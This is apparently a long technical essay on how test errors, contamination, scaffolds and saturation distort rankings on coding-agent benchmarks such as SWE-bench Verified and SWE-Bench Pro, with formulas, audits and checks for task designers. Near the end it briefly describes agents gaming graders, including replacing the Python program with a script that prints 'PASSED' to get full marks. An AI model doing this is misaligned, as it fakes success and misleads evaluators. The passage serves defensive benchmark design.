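p′ = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − r − f).

Subtracting one model's formula from another's cancels the first f, so the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − r − f. The table shows this gap for two models with true pass rates of 0.3 and 0.8. The last column gives the estimated number of attempts an evaluator needs to tell the models apart, calculated with the same rule as for contamination.

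| r | f | Observed rate, weaker model | Observed rate, stronger model | Gap in points | Attempts needed, relative to perfect grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 5 | 28 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 25 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | −10 | the order stays wrong |

Very strict tests make this task look too hard for both models, and lax tests make it look fairly easy. In the fourth row, the tests accept correct and wrong solutions equally often, so the task seems moderately difficult but has a discriminant of zero. In the last row, the tests accept wrong solutions more often than correct ones, so the weaker model scores higher.

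If r is zero, this formula is the same as the contamination formula, with f in place of c. So pass rates alone can't show whether models passed because they remembered the solution or because the tests were lax.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula for AI graders, along with a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (p′ − f) / (1 − r − f).

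To use the formula, an evaluator needs estimates of r and f, for example from experts who check a sample of solutions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the formula to human graders. It calls 1 − r − f the grader's discrimination and notes that the correction is impossible when this value is zero. Even when the correction is possible, it doesn't restore the lost precision. With r at 0.9, an observed pass rate of 8% with a standard error of 1 point becomes a corrected rate of 80% with a standard error of 10 points.

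### When the errors differ between models

The formula for the gap assumes that r and f are the same for both models. Suppose instead that the tests accept all the weaker model's correct solutions, reject 70% of the stronger model's, and never accept a wrong one. The observed pass rate is then 0.30 for the weaker model and 0.24 for the stronger. The weaker model scores higher whenever the tests reject more than 62.5% of the stronger model's correct solutions.

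When two models are close in ability, even a small difference in how often over-strict tests reject their correct solutions can erase the gap between their scores. For example, two models might have true pass rates of 95% and 98% on a benchmark where 30% of the tasks have over-strict tests. If those tests reject 50% of the weaker model's correct solutions and 60% of the stronger model's, the weaker model scores 80.8% and the stronger one 80.4%.

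Stronger models can be at a disadvantage when they make a sensible choice that the tests don't accept, as with the angle conversion in the cosine task. They can also have an advantage, for instance if they know the project well enough to guess what its developers would have done.

*Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026), a study of automatic bug repair, shows how far r can differ between models. It looked for solutions that exactly matched the developer's own fix. These should always pass, so any recorded failure is a grading error. GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA, a model trained to repair code, both produced such copies for some of the same Java bugs. On those bugs, the archived results recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies and 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's as failures. If both models had fixed half of all bugs correctly and these error rates applied to all their correct fixes, GPT-4 would have scored 33% and RepairLLaMA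 49%. The errors came from the software that ran the tests, not from over-strict requirements, but they distort a comparison in the same way.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in the tests or instructions of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too strict about how the solution was written. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the instructions didn't mention. A further 5.1% had other faults.

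A task from the code checker pylint illustrates over-strict tests. The issue is a request for a diagram-drawing tool to use type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import this function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. A model that writes an equally good function under another name fails with an import error before the tests check what its code does.

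In a task from SymPy, the tests cover more than the instructions. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by p. The instructions describe only one problem, which is that the function misses the answer 0 when the remainder is a multiple of p. But the developers fixed two other reported problems in the same change, and the tests check all three. OpenAI says models often fixed the problem described but failed the tests for the other two.

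The percentages correspond to 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share is probably higher, because the engineers didn't review the other 362 tasks. But o3 passed those tasks consistently, so they are less likely to have over-strict tests, and the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit was also a poor way to find lax tests, because they usually make a task easier to pass and therefore less likely to be selected for review. The engineers found no material fault in the other 56 tasks they reviewed, so o3's failures there are more likely to reflect real difficulty.

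### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, partly because it showed fewer signs of contamination. According to *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, a professional engineer had reviewed every problem, clarified its description and removed ambiguous tests. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks and withdrew its recommendation.

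An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts to solve them. OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the project's code, ran tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they could not find faults in tasks the filter had missed.

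OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

- Over-strict tests require details that the instructions leave open, like the function name in the pylint task. They raise r.
- Underspecified instructions leave out something that the tests check and that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer, as in the SymPy task. This also raises r.
- Lax tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass. They raise f.
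- Misleading instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. The Decoder describes a task from the OpenLibrary project that asks for one space where the test expects two. This raises r most for the models that follow instructions exactly.

The reviews agreed more on how many tasks were broken than on what was wrong with them. The engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often gave a task several labels. They differed most on lax tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

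### Why a score can exceed the share of sound tasks

OpenAI says the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. The table shows the minimum number of broken tasks it passed, assuming it passed all the others.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed at 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
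| Tasks not judged broken | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks with lax tests as the main fault | about 30 | about 69 |
| Other broken tasks passed, at least | about 26 | about 36 |

Even if the model passed every task with lax tests, those tasks would account for only some of these passes. It must also have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks with over-strict tests, underspecified instructions or misleading instructions. A task that OpenAI classes as broken is therefore not necessarily impossible to pass.

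*SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97% by September 2026. If that score covers all 500 tasks with their original tests, the agent passed 485 of them. OpenAI's engineers found 82 of the tasks faulty, so even if the agent passed all 418 others, it also passed at least 67 faulty ones. Lax tests probably don't explain these passes, because the engineers mostly found over-strict tests and unstated requirements.

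An agent can meet an unstated requirement by guessing it, inferring it from the project's code or remembering the original fix. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to pass underspecified tests. Such a task can still separate models, but partly by how much they remember. Contamination lowers r for the models that have it, and their lead may be weak evidence of how well they program.

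### What happens when the tests are loosened

An evaluator can measure how much over-strict tests affect a ranking by loosening the tests and regrading the failed solutions. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. They first gave two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the instructions and tests for each task. They counted a task as over-strict only if both judges concluded that its tests would reject a reasonable correct solution.

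The judges flagged 89% of the tasks that human auditors had found over-strict and 4% of those known to be fine. They flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). The 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. Flagged tasks were harder on average, but the gap in solve rates was still more than 50 percentage points among tasks that human annotators had rated equally difficult.

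Opus 5.5 then rewrote the over-strict requirements, and Aggarwal and Hu regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed only the tests meant to check the fix. Of these, 1,331 (61%) now passed. If the correct solutions were these and the roughly 1,080 that had originally passed on the flagged tasks, the original tests rejected 55% of correct solutions, which is a rough estimate of r. If that share was the same for every agent, the tests shrank the gaps between agents on these tasks by more than half.

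However, some of the new passes are probably wrong solutions, because loosening any test lets more solutions through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed. Most of these passes came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the solutions they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The new passes on the flagged tasks are therefore only an upper limit on the credit that submissions had lost.

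Counting every new pass would add 33 to 60 tasks to each submission's score and change the rank of 28 of the 30. The table shows four of them.

| Submission | Tasks solved | Added | New total | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Opus 4.5 | 396 | 41 | 437 | 1 | 3 |
| TRAE, Doubao-Seed-Code | 394 | 45 | 439 | 3 | 1 |
| JoyCode | 373 | 33 | 406 | 14 | 24 |
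| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.2 | 359 | 60 | 419 | 23 | 14 |

When the tests are loosened, GPT-5.2 goes from 14 tasks behind JoyCode to 13 ahead. The gap between the highest and lowest of the 30 scores grows only from 43 tasks to 50, so loosening the tests reorders the submissions more than it spreads them out. This suggests that the original tests were harsher on some submissions than on others.

Repairing a task doesn't guarantee that it will separate models. In another pylint task, the issue says that the program should stop storing data in a particular folder and follow a standard that specifies a different one. The original test instead requires a third location, meant for temporary files. All 30 submissions failed the original test and passed the repaired one, so neither version distinguished between them. The repaired test is also too lax, since it would accept an unsuitable folder such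 as /tmp/pylint.

### What happens when the tests are strengthened

Researchers had found lax tests in coding benchmarks before they examined SWE-bench. In 2023, HumanEval+ added generated inputs to HumanEval, which exposed wrong solutions that the original tests had accepted, according to *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026). The same paper cites evidence that annotation errors distort the rankings on benchmarks where models translate questions into SQL. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that when tests are sparse, a ranking partly measures which wrong programs happen to pass them.

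Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to SWE-bench in *UTBoost*. They had GPT-4o write additional tests for each task, then ran them on the reference solution and on the agents' solutions that had passed the original tests. Whenever an agent's solution behaved differently from the reference, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had missed something. In one task from the plotting library seaborn, a curve-fitting function must handle missing data. The original test removed values from both columns at once, so an agent's solution passed even though it crashed when only one column had gaps.

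"UTBoost: Rigorous Evaluation of Coding Agents on SWE-Bench" reports 36 tasks with insufficient tests in SWE-bench Verified and the smaller SWE-bench Lite. It also reports that the program that reads the test logs sometimes treated a line of description as the name of a test. Correcting both problems exposed 345 wrong solutions that had counted as passes, and changed 18 of 44 ranks on SWE-bench Lite and 11 of 45 on SWE-bench Verified.

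The top of the SWE-bench Verified ranking shows why we can't assume that tests have equal error rates for all agents. Amazon Q Developer Agent had led devlo by 55.0% to 54.2%. Correcting the tests removed seven of Amazon's passes and three of devlo's, leaving both at 53.6%. If the lax tests had had the same error rate for both agents, correcting them should have widened the gap, but it closed.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project by some of the same researchers, found far more wrong solutions. The researchers first had a model write extra tests, especially for code related to the fix that no test had yet run. They then had it write plausible but wrong solutions, and added tests to catch those that still passed. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 solutions from the 30 leading agents that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, lowering the agents' scores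 by an average of 14.6 points. UTBoost's extra tests rejected only 105 of the same solutions (about 1%).

Harder tasks didn't have better tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the agents' original scores were much lower, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points.

The number of wrong solutions depends partly on what the instructions require. In one Django task, developers have to pass a database password to another program in a new way. The reference solution converts the password to text first, but 25 agents' solutions don't. Yu, Cao and colleagues count these as wrong because they fail if the password is a number. But the issue describing the task, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a reviewer could argue that the new test is too strict.

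The researchers checked their own tests for this problem and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks demanded details specific to the reference solution. They corrected these tests before calculating the final scores. When they instead did not strengthen the tests for those 53 tasks, the average drop was 11.2 points. Adding tests to reduce f can therefore raise r unless someone also checks the new tests.

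The submission pairing the TRAE scaffold with the Doubao-Seed-Code model appears in both studies and originally scored 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests lower its score to 62.2% and move it from first place to fifth. With Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests, it scores as much as 87.8% and rises from third to first.

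## When can a whole benchmark no longer rank the best models?

A benchmark can stop ranking the best models while it still ranks weaker ones well. This happens when the best models pass and fail mostly the same tasks and pass about equal numbers of the rest. On SWE-bench Verified, the ten leading agents on the official leaderboard (an agent is a model in its scaffold) get the same result on two-thirds of the tasks. Standard statistical tests find no significant difference between agents in adjacent ranks, even though all ten still fail more than 20% of the tasks.

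### How many tasks still separate the leaders?

Liu and colleagues used the per-task results that SWE-bench's maintainers had published as of 30 July 2026, and ran no models themselves. For any group of agents, they define the benchmark's effective size as the number of tasks that at least one agent passed and at least one failed.

| Group | All pass | All fail | Results differ | Effective share of the 500 tasks |
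|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 | 64% |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 | 42% |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 | 33% |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 | 21% |
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 | 7% |

For all 134 agents, the effective share is 94%. Some of the decline would occur on any benchmark, since removing agents from a group can only reduce the number of tasks on which they differ, so it is fairer to compare groups of the same size. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 299 tasks, score 54% on average instead of 77%, and they still differ on 54% of the tasks.

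Liu and colleagues also calculated KR-20, a standard estimate of how closely scores on one test would agree with scores on a similar test. It was 0.994 for all 134 agents but 0.475 for the top ten. Psychometricians usually want at least 0.70 for research on groups and 0.90 for decisions about individuals.

### Why overlapping solutions make small leads hard to read

The leading agents also solve mostly the same tasks. For each pair of agents, Liu and colleagues measured the share of the weaker agent's solved tasks that the stronger one also solved. Among the 16 agents that solved at least 370 tasks, the median overlap was 93.5%. If each agent's successes were spread randomly across the tasks, the expected overlap would equal the stronger agent's score, and the median would be 77.4%.

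Overlap easily exceeds that baseline, because the baseline treats all tasks as equally hard, while agents at any level tend to solve the same easy tasks. It did so in every band of scores, by 16 points among the leaders and by 34 points among agents with 100 to 199 solved tasks. The high overlap still means that combining the leaders gains little. Together the top ten solve 449 tasks, 53 more than the best agent alone.

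Overlap doesn't prevent a ranking by itself, though. When two agents attempt the same tasks, the usual comparison is McNemar's test, which looks only at the tasks where their results differ. Suppose that b tasks are solved by the first agent alone and c by the second alone. If the agents were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either one. The difference is significant at the 5% level when, roughly,

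|b − c| ≥ 1.96 √(b + c).

If the stronger agent solved every task the weaker one did, a lead of six tasks would be significant (p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03). But the top two agents each solve 396 tasks, including 18 that the other fails. Agents ranked next to each other in the top thirty differ on a median of 61 tasks, so one would need a lead of about 16 tasks to count as better, while the median lead is one.

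The test found no significant difference between the agents in any of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. It does find differences when agents' scores are further apart. On the full SWE-bench test set, with 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, it separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

Adding more tasks of the same kind would be an expensive solution. If the rates of disagreement stay the same, the benchmark has to grow by a factor of

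k = 1.96² (b + c) / (b − c)².

Suppose two agents get different results on 54 of 500 tasks and one leads by two tasks, which is typical of neighbours among the leaders. The benchmark would need to be about 52 times larger, or 26,000 tasks, for that lead to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the disagreements instead favoured one agent by 60% to 40%, about 900 tasks would be enough.

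### Two or three tiers instead of thirty ranks

Because single ranks mean so little, Liu and colleagues sorted the top thirty agents into tiers. They went down the leaderboard and started a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the leader of the current one. The result was three tiers, of 8, 12 and 10 agents. Running many tests at the 5% level produces some false positives, and after correcting for these, only two tiers remained, of 19 and 11 agents.

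Agents in the same tier aren't necessarily equal, and the boundaries between tiers are partly arbitrary. In the three-tier version, the last agent in the first tier solved only four more tasks than the first agent in the second. Another option is to give each model a range of plausible ranks, as *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) proposes.

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) puts the whole top ten of SWE-bench Verified in one tier under a stricter safeguard against false splits. The top ten spanned 19.2 points and three tiers in September 2024, but only 3.6 points by September 2026. The test needs a gap of about 6.3 points to detect a difference 80% of the time. Models ranked next to each other in the top ten were also inseparable on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks on desktop computers.

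Dong and colleagues then checked whether better tests would restore a ranking. They regraded the agents with Yu, Cao and colleagues' strengthened tests, which reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied. But deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about 8, so almost any change to the results would reshuffle close neighbours. The strengthened tests did help to identify a leading group, as they cut the top tier from 23 of the 30 agents to 5.

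Leaderboards elsewhere separate models more reliably. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined whether two leaderboards had enough questions to detect the observed gaps between models 80% of the time. One had too few for 11 of 40 pairs of models, and the other had too few for 4 of 9 neighbouring pairs.

### How much of a rank belongs to the scaffold?

Even a clear lead on the leaderboard would not show which model is better, because the scaffold also affects the score. In Liu and colleagues' data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores from 33.6% to 63.4% across nine scaffolds. That 29.8-point range is more than three times the 8.8-point spread of the top thirty.

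The scaffold alone doesn't explain the whole range. The highest score matches one AgentScope's developers report for a system that made four separate attempts at each task and used a second, specially trained model to choose among them. There are also two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same name. Anthropic reported 49% for the updated version in a minimal scaffold, while Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists a version dated October 2024, the one AgentScope used, at 38%. Chance and unrecorded changes also affect scores. When teams later resubmitted the same model and scaffold, the scores differed by a median of 5.4 points.

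In 2025 Epoch AI judged that the scaffold determined performance on SWE-bench Verified as much as the model did. Bulut tested this in November 2026 by modeling an agent's ability as the sum of a model effect, a scaffold effect and an effect specific to the pair. The last effect covers cases where a scaffold suits one model better than another, and also differences between runs. He then estimated how much each effect contributed to the variance in ability.

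| Results used | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, overlapping designs only | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, overlapping designs only | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is the least reliable because 93 of its 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so a good result could be due to the model or the scaffold. The rows for overlapping designs include only models that ran in several scaffolds and scaffolds that ran several models. For SWE-bench Verified, this leaves ten of each, and the interval for the scaffold's share runs from 2% to 39%. Terminal-Bench has more overlap, and there the model clearly matters most.

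Scaffolds can account for a small share of the variance and still determine the order of the leading models. On Terminal-Bench, the scaffold's variance is 0.22, so its standard deviation is about 0.47 in log-odds. A scaffold one standard deviation better would raise a model's pass rate on a task from 50% to about 62%. The model's share of the variance is large partly because the data include very weak models as well as strong ones. Among leaders of similar ability, the same differences between scaffolds would account for a larger share.

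A fixed correction for each scaffold would not solve the problem either, because a scaffold's effect depends on the model. In Bulut's data, the software company EPAM's agent scores 53% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 26% with GPT-4o, which reaches 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. Liu and colleagues found significant effects of this kind in six of nine comparisons. *Agent psychometrics* adds the abilities of model and scaffold. Bulut found this a good approximation, though a term for the specific pair was statistically necessary. When he predicted a new pair's score on SWE-bench Verified from other runs of its model and scaffold, he was off by 7.4 points on average. That is accurate enough for a rough forecast, but the error is twice the spread of the top ten scores.

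Evaluators can avoid much of this by running every model in the same scaffold. The evaluation company Vals AI mostly does this, using a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent. In that scaffold, GPT-5.5 scores 82.6%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 82.0%. In OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, GPT-5.5 scores 76.4%, which would put it well behind Claude Opus 4.7. Using the same scaffold gives a fairer comparison, but a buyer who plans to use Codex would need the Codex result.

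### Saturation and stagnation

When the best models score alike, they may have nearly solved the benchmark or they may all be stuck at the same level. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark stagnated when it can't reliably separate the best models, and saturated when their scores are also close to the highest attainable score.

To measure this, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, on a benchmark of n tasks:

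R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^α)

S = e^(−R²).

R is the gap between the two scores divided by an estimate of the gap's standard error. The saturation index S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with that error, and close to 0 when it is large. Akhtar and colleagues call S high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, so they set the exponent α to 0.5 to keep size from dominating the result. This treats 500 tasks as if there were only about 22.

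For a benchmark of 500 tasks on which the top model scores 80% and the fifth scores 77%, the sum in the square brackets is 0.16 + 0.177 = 0.337. Dividing by 22.4 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.123. R is then 0.03/0.123 = 0.24, and S is 0.94. The table repeats the calculation for much lower scores and for an exponent of 1, which counts every task in full.

| Best score | Fifth score | Exponent | R | Index S |
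|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77% | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| 80% | 77% | 1 | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 17% | 1 | 1.22 | 0.22 |

The index shows whether the top scores are close together, but not whether the benchmark is solved. Its value is almost the same whether the best model fails a fifth of the tasks or four-fifths of them.

Changing the exponent moves the first example from "very high" to "low" saturation, although the scores are the same. R is still below 1.96, so the difference between the first and fifth models would not be significant in an ordinary test. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across their 60 benchmarks, the order from most to least saturated stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five. Their main finding, that 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation,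 therefore depends heavily on the exponent.

### What predicts a high index?

Age and the number of tasks were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was a consistent predictor when Akhtar and colleagues analysed it together with other properties. They suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed benchmark, though the data can't establish the cause.

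Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. With 10,000 tasks instead of 500, scores of 80% and 77% would give an index of 0.77 instead of 0.94. The result still matters in practice, because testing on more tasks can reveal smaller gaps.

Several features meant to prevent saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice questions, and varied wording did not reliably prevent saturation. Multilingual benchmarks appeared more resistant than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Citations no longer significantly predicted saturation once the analysis accounted for age.

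Private test sets didn't appear to help either, but the evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks had one. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% interval for the true share of saturated benchmarks among those with private tests would be about 7% to 93%. Keeping tests private may prevent contamination even if it doesn't help distinguish the best models.

### Is the best score so far a ceiling?

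The true ceiling of a benchmark is rarely known, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score observed so far. The best model is therefore always at the ceiling, and every stagnated benchmark looks saturated too. They acknowledge this problem when discussing LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark whose top five models scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of each other. Its index is 0.99, but they describe it as stagnated rather than solved.

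SWE-bench Verified allows a direct test of the assumption. On the official leaderboard, the best score is 79.2% and the fifth-best is at least 76.4%, so the index is at least 0.95. But 79.2% was not the ceiling, because later models did better on the same 500 tasks. By September 2026, Vals AI had recorded a best score of 97.0% and a fifth-best of 95.4%. These scores give a slightly lower index of 0.92, even though the models were much closer to solving every task.

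The rise is visible within a single family of models in a single scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.4%, Opus 4.6 78.2%, Opus 4.7 82.0%, Opus 4.8 88.6% and Opus 5 97.0%. Memorised fixes may account for some of the increase, but the earlier plateau was clearly not a limit of the benchmark. The official leaderboard may have fallen behind because, according to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, it has accepted only submissions from academic teams and research institutions since November 2025.

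Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated, so it has since stopped running it on new models. Even so, the scores near 100% separate some leaders better than the official scores do. Opus 5 failed 15 tasks and the tenth-placed model, GLM 5.3 Flash, failed 40, so their results differ on at most 55 tasks. Even if they differed on all 55, a lead of 15 tasks would be significant by McNemar's test, and Opus 5 leads by 25.

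Stagnation can also occur at much lower scores, as on SlopCodeBench, where the published counts don't distinguish any two of the top five models, according to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026). Outside coding, Majumdar (2026) found in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that, among benchmarks with a high index, all the mathematics benchmarks had near-perfect top scores, but most of the writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum.

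### Stagnation caused by the scoring

The best models sometimes tie only because the scoring discards the differences between them. Dong and colleagues showed this with ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which a better solution earns a higher score. The contest scores separated the top ten models into three tiers. When the researchers regraded the same runs pass/fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and all ten fell into one tier.

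Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score split the best of the newer models into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then scored zero on every problem. Giving partial credit up to the median human's score didn't help either, because nearly half the runs were already above that level and the credit didn't reflect how far above it they were.

However, finer scores do not always separate models better. On SWE-fficiency, which tests how well models can make code run faster, pass/fail scoring separated seven models into four tiers, while the official continuous score put them all in one. The official score is a harmonic mean, which gives very low values heavy weight, so a model's failed tasks largely determined its result.

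## How can a designer tell a saturated task from a hard one or a faulty one?

A designer can't tell from the results alone why every model passes a task or why every model fails it, so further checks are needed. The checks below start with the one that takes the least effort. If an early check exposes a fault, the designer should repair the task before going on.

### Pass levels and control runs

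The designer first sorts tasks by pass rate to see which need a diagnosis. A single model may pass every attempt or none on most tasks. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, analysed up to eight attempts by Qwen3-Coder-480B at each of 45,769 tasks. The model passed every attempt on 49.8% of the tasks and none on 32.5%, leaving 17.7% with mixed results.

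The same pass rate can have different causes. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines the production records of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks, including 555 proposed tasks that never made it in. Proposals that reviewers rejected for ambiguous instructions averaged a 17% pass rate, and those with broken or unpredictable environments averaged 18%. Proposals that were too hard, or had tests fitted too closely to one solution, averaged 10%. Tasks with tests that an agent could trick averaged 41%, so a middling pass rate doesn't prove that a task is sound.

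The designer next runs two controls, submitting the reference solution, which should pass, and an empty solution, which should fail. Dan and colleagues ran both on all 642 tasks of their repaired SWE-Bench Pro, and *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark on repairing broken computer systems, uses the same pair. If the reference solution fails, a model's failure on that task is no evidence about its ability, and neither is a model's pass if the empty solution passes.

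Lue Chee Lip and colleagues used such controls on the 125 tasks that no agent had honestly passed. They labeled each task with the first description in this table that fit it.

| Finding | Tasks | What the designer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution failed | 14 | Repair the task |
| Infrastructure errors caused at least half the failures | 8 | Fix the environment and run the models again |
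| Agents could pass only by tricking the tests | 4 | Redesign or exclude the task |
| The reference solution passed every recorded run | 78 | Keep it as a candidate for a hard task |
| Too little evidence that a solution exists | 21 | Leave the question open |

More than a third of the apparently hard tasks therefore lacked the evidence to be called hard. `iron-codex`, one of the 78 candidates, has a score of zero. Agents failed it 33 times, and half of the failed attempts produced more than 275,000 tokens (word fragments) of output. `pipeline-tied-weights` also has a score of zero, but all 18 attempts ended in infrastructure errors before the agents had done any real work.

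A designer should run the reference solution several times. If a flaky test rejects a correct solution 20% of the time, the reference solution has an 80% chance of passing a single run, but only a 33% chance of passing five in a row. For 53 of the 78 candidates, the records contain only one run of the reference solution.

### Why a passing reference solution isn't enough

Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes and every other solution fails. A passing reference solution confirms this for only one correct solution, and an atypical one, because developers often write a fix and its tests together. OpenAI notes that such tests can be too strict because their purpose was to check that particular change.

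One SWE-Bench Pro task concerns a program that lists the applications on a Mac. When the program can't read an application's name, the tests require it to use the folder name without the extension, so Sample.app becomes Sample. The reference solution does this and passes, but the original instructions omitted this step, and agents reported Sample.app and failed. After Dan and colleagues added the missing detail, five systems solved the task, which no earlier configuration had solved.

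To catch such faults, the designer needs correct solutions from people or models who haven't seen the reference solution. These should differ in naming, structure and method, and someone has to confirm they are correct without relying on the tests. If the tests reject one of them, either the tests or the instructions need fixing.

When the tests accept every correct solution tried, the conclusion depends on how many there were. If the tests reject a share r of all correct solutions, the chance that m independently written ones all pass is (1 − r)^m. At 95% confidence, five passes rule out only values of r above 45%, and ten rule out those above 26%. A handful of solutions will usually reveal that the tests require a function name nobody could guess, but it can easily miss a conflict that affects fewer correct solutions.

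The designer also needs deliberately wrong solutions, such as one that fixes only the reported example or always returns the same value. In another SWE-Bench Pro task, the tests covered only the error handling of a new cache, so a function for reading the cache could always return false and still pass.

Some of the wrong solutions should attack the grading. In SWE-Bench Pro's original set-up, an agent could replace the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED" and get full marks without editing any of the project's code. Dan and colleagues closed this loophole by grading each change in a fresh environment. *Incident-Arena* has agents try to game every task. If all these attempts fail, the tests can catch those mistakes and tricks, but they may miss others.

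### People and reworded instructions

If a person can solve the task from the same instructions the models get, the instructions contain enough information for at least one competent reader. Dan and colleagues tested repairs this way. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the edited text, and they added the edit to the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

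A correct human solution that fails is strong evidence of a fault. If the person can't write a correct solution at all, the task may be hard, or the person may lack the right expertise. Dan and colleagues made the second explanation less likely by having engineers work in languages they use professionally. Estimating a task's difficulty is no substitute for solving it. The work is labor-intensive, with 23 engineers spending a total of 404 hours judging 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task.

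Changing the instructions takes less work. A paraphrase contains the same information, so a large rise in the pass rate means the original wording was causing failures. If the designer instead adds a detail that the tests require, a sharp rise for all models suggests the instructions were incomplete. Dan and colleagues report on 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every earlier configuration had failed 18 of them, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

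If models fail a task but succeed once they're told which file to change, the task is probably sound, and finding the file was the hard part. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose giving models increasingly generous hints about the solution while keeping the model, tests and time limit fixed, but they haven't run the experiment.

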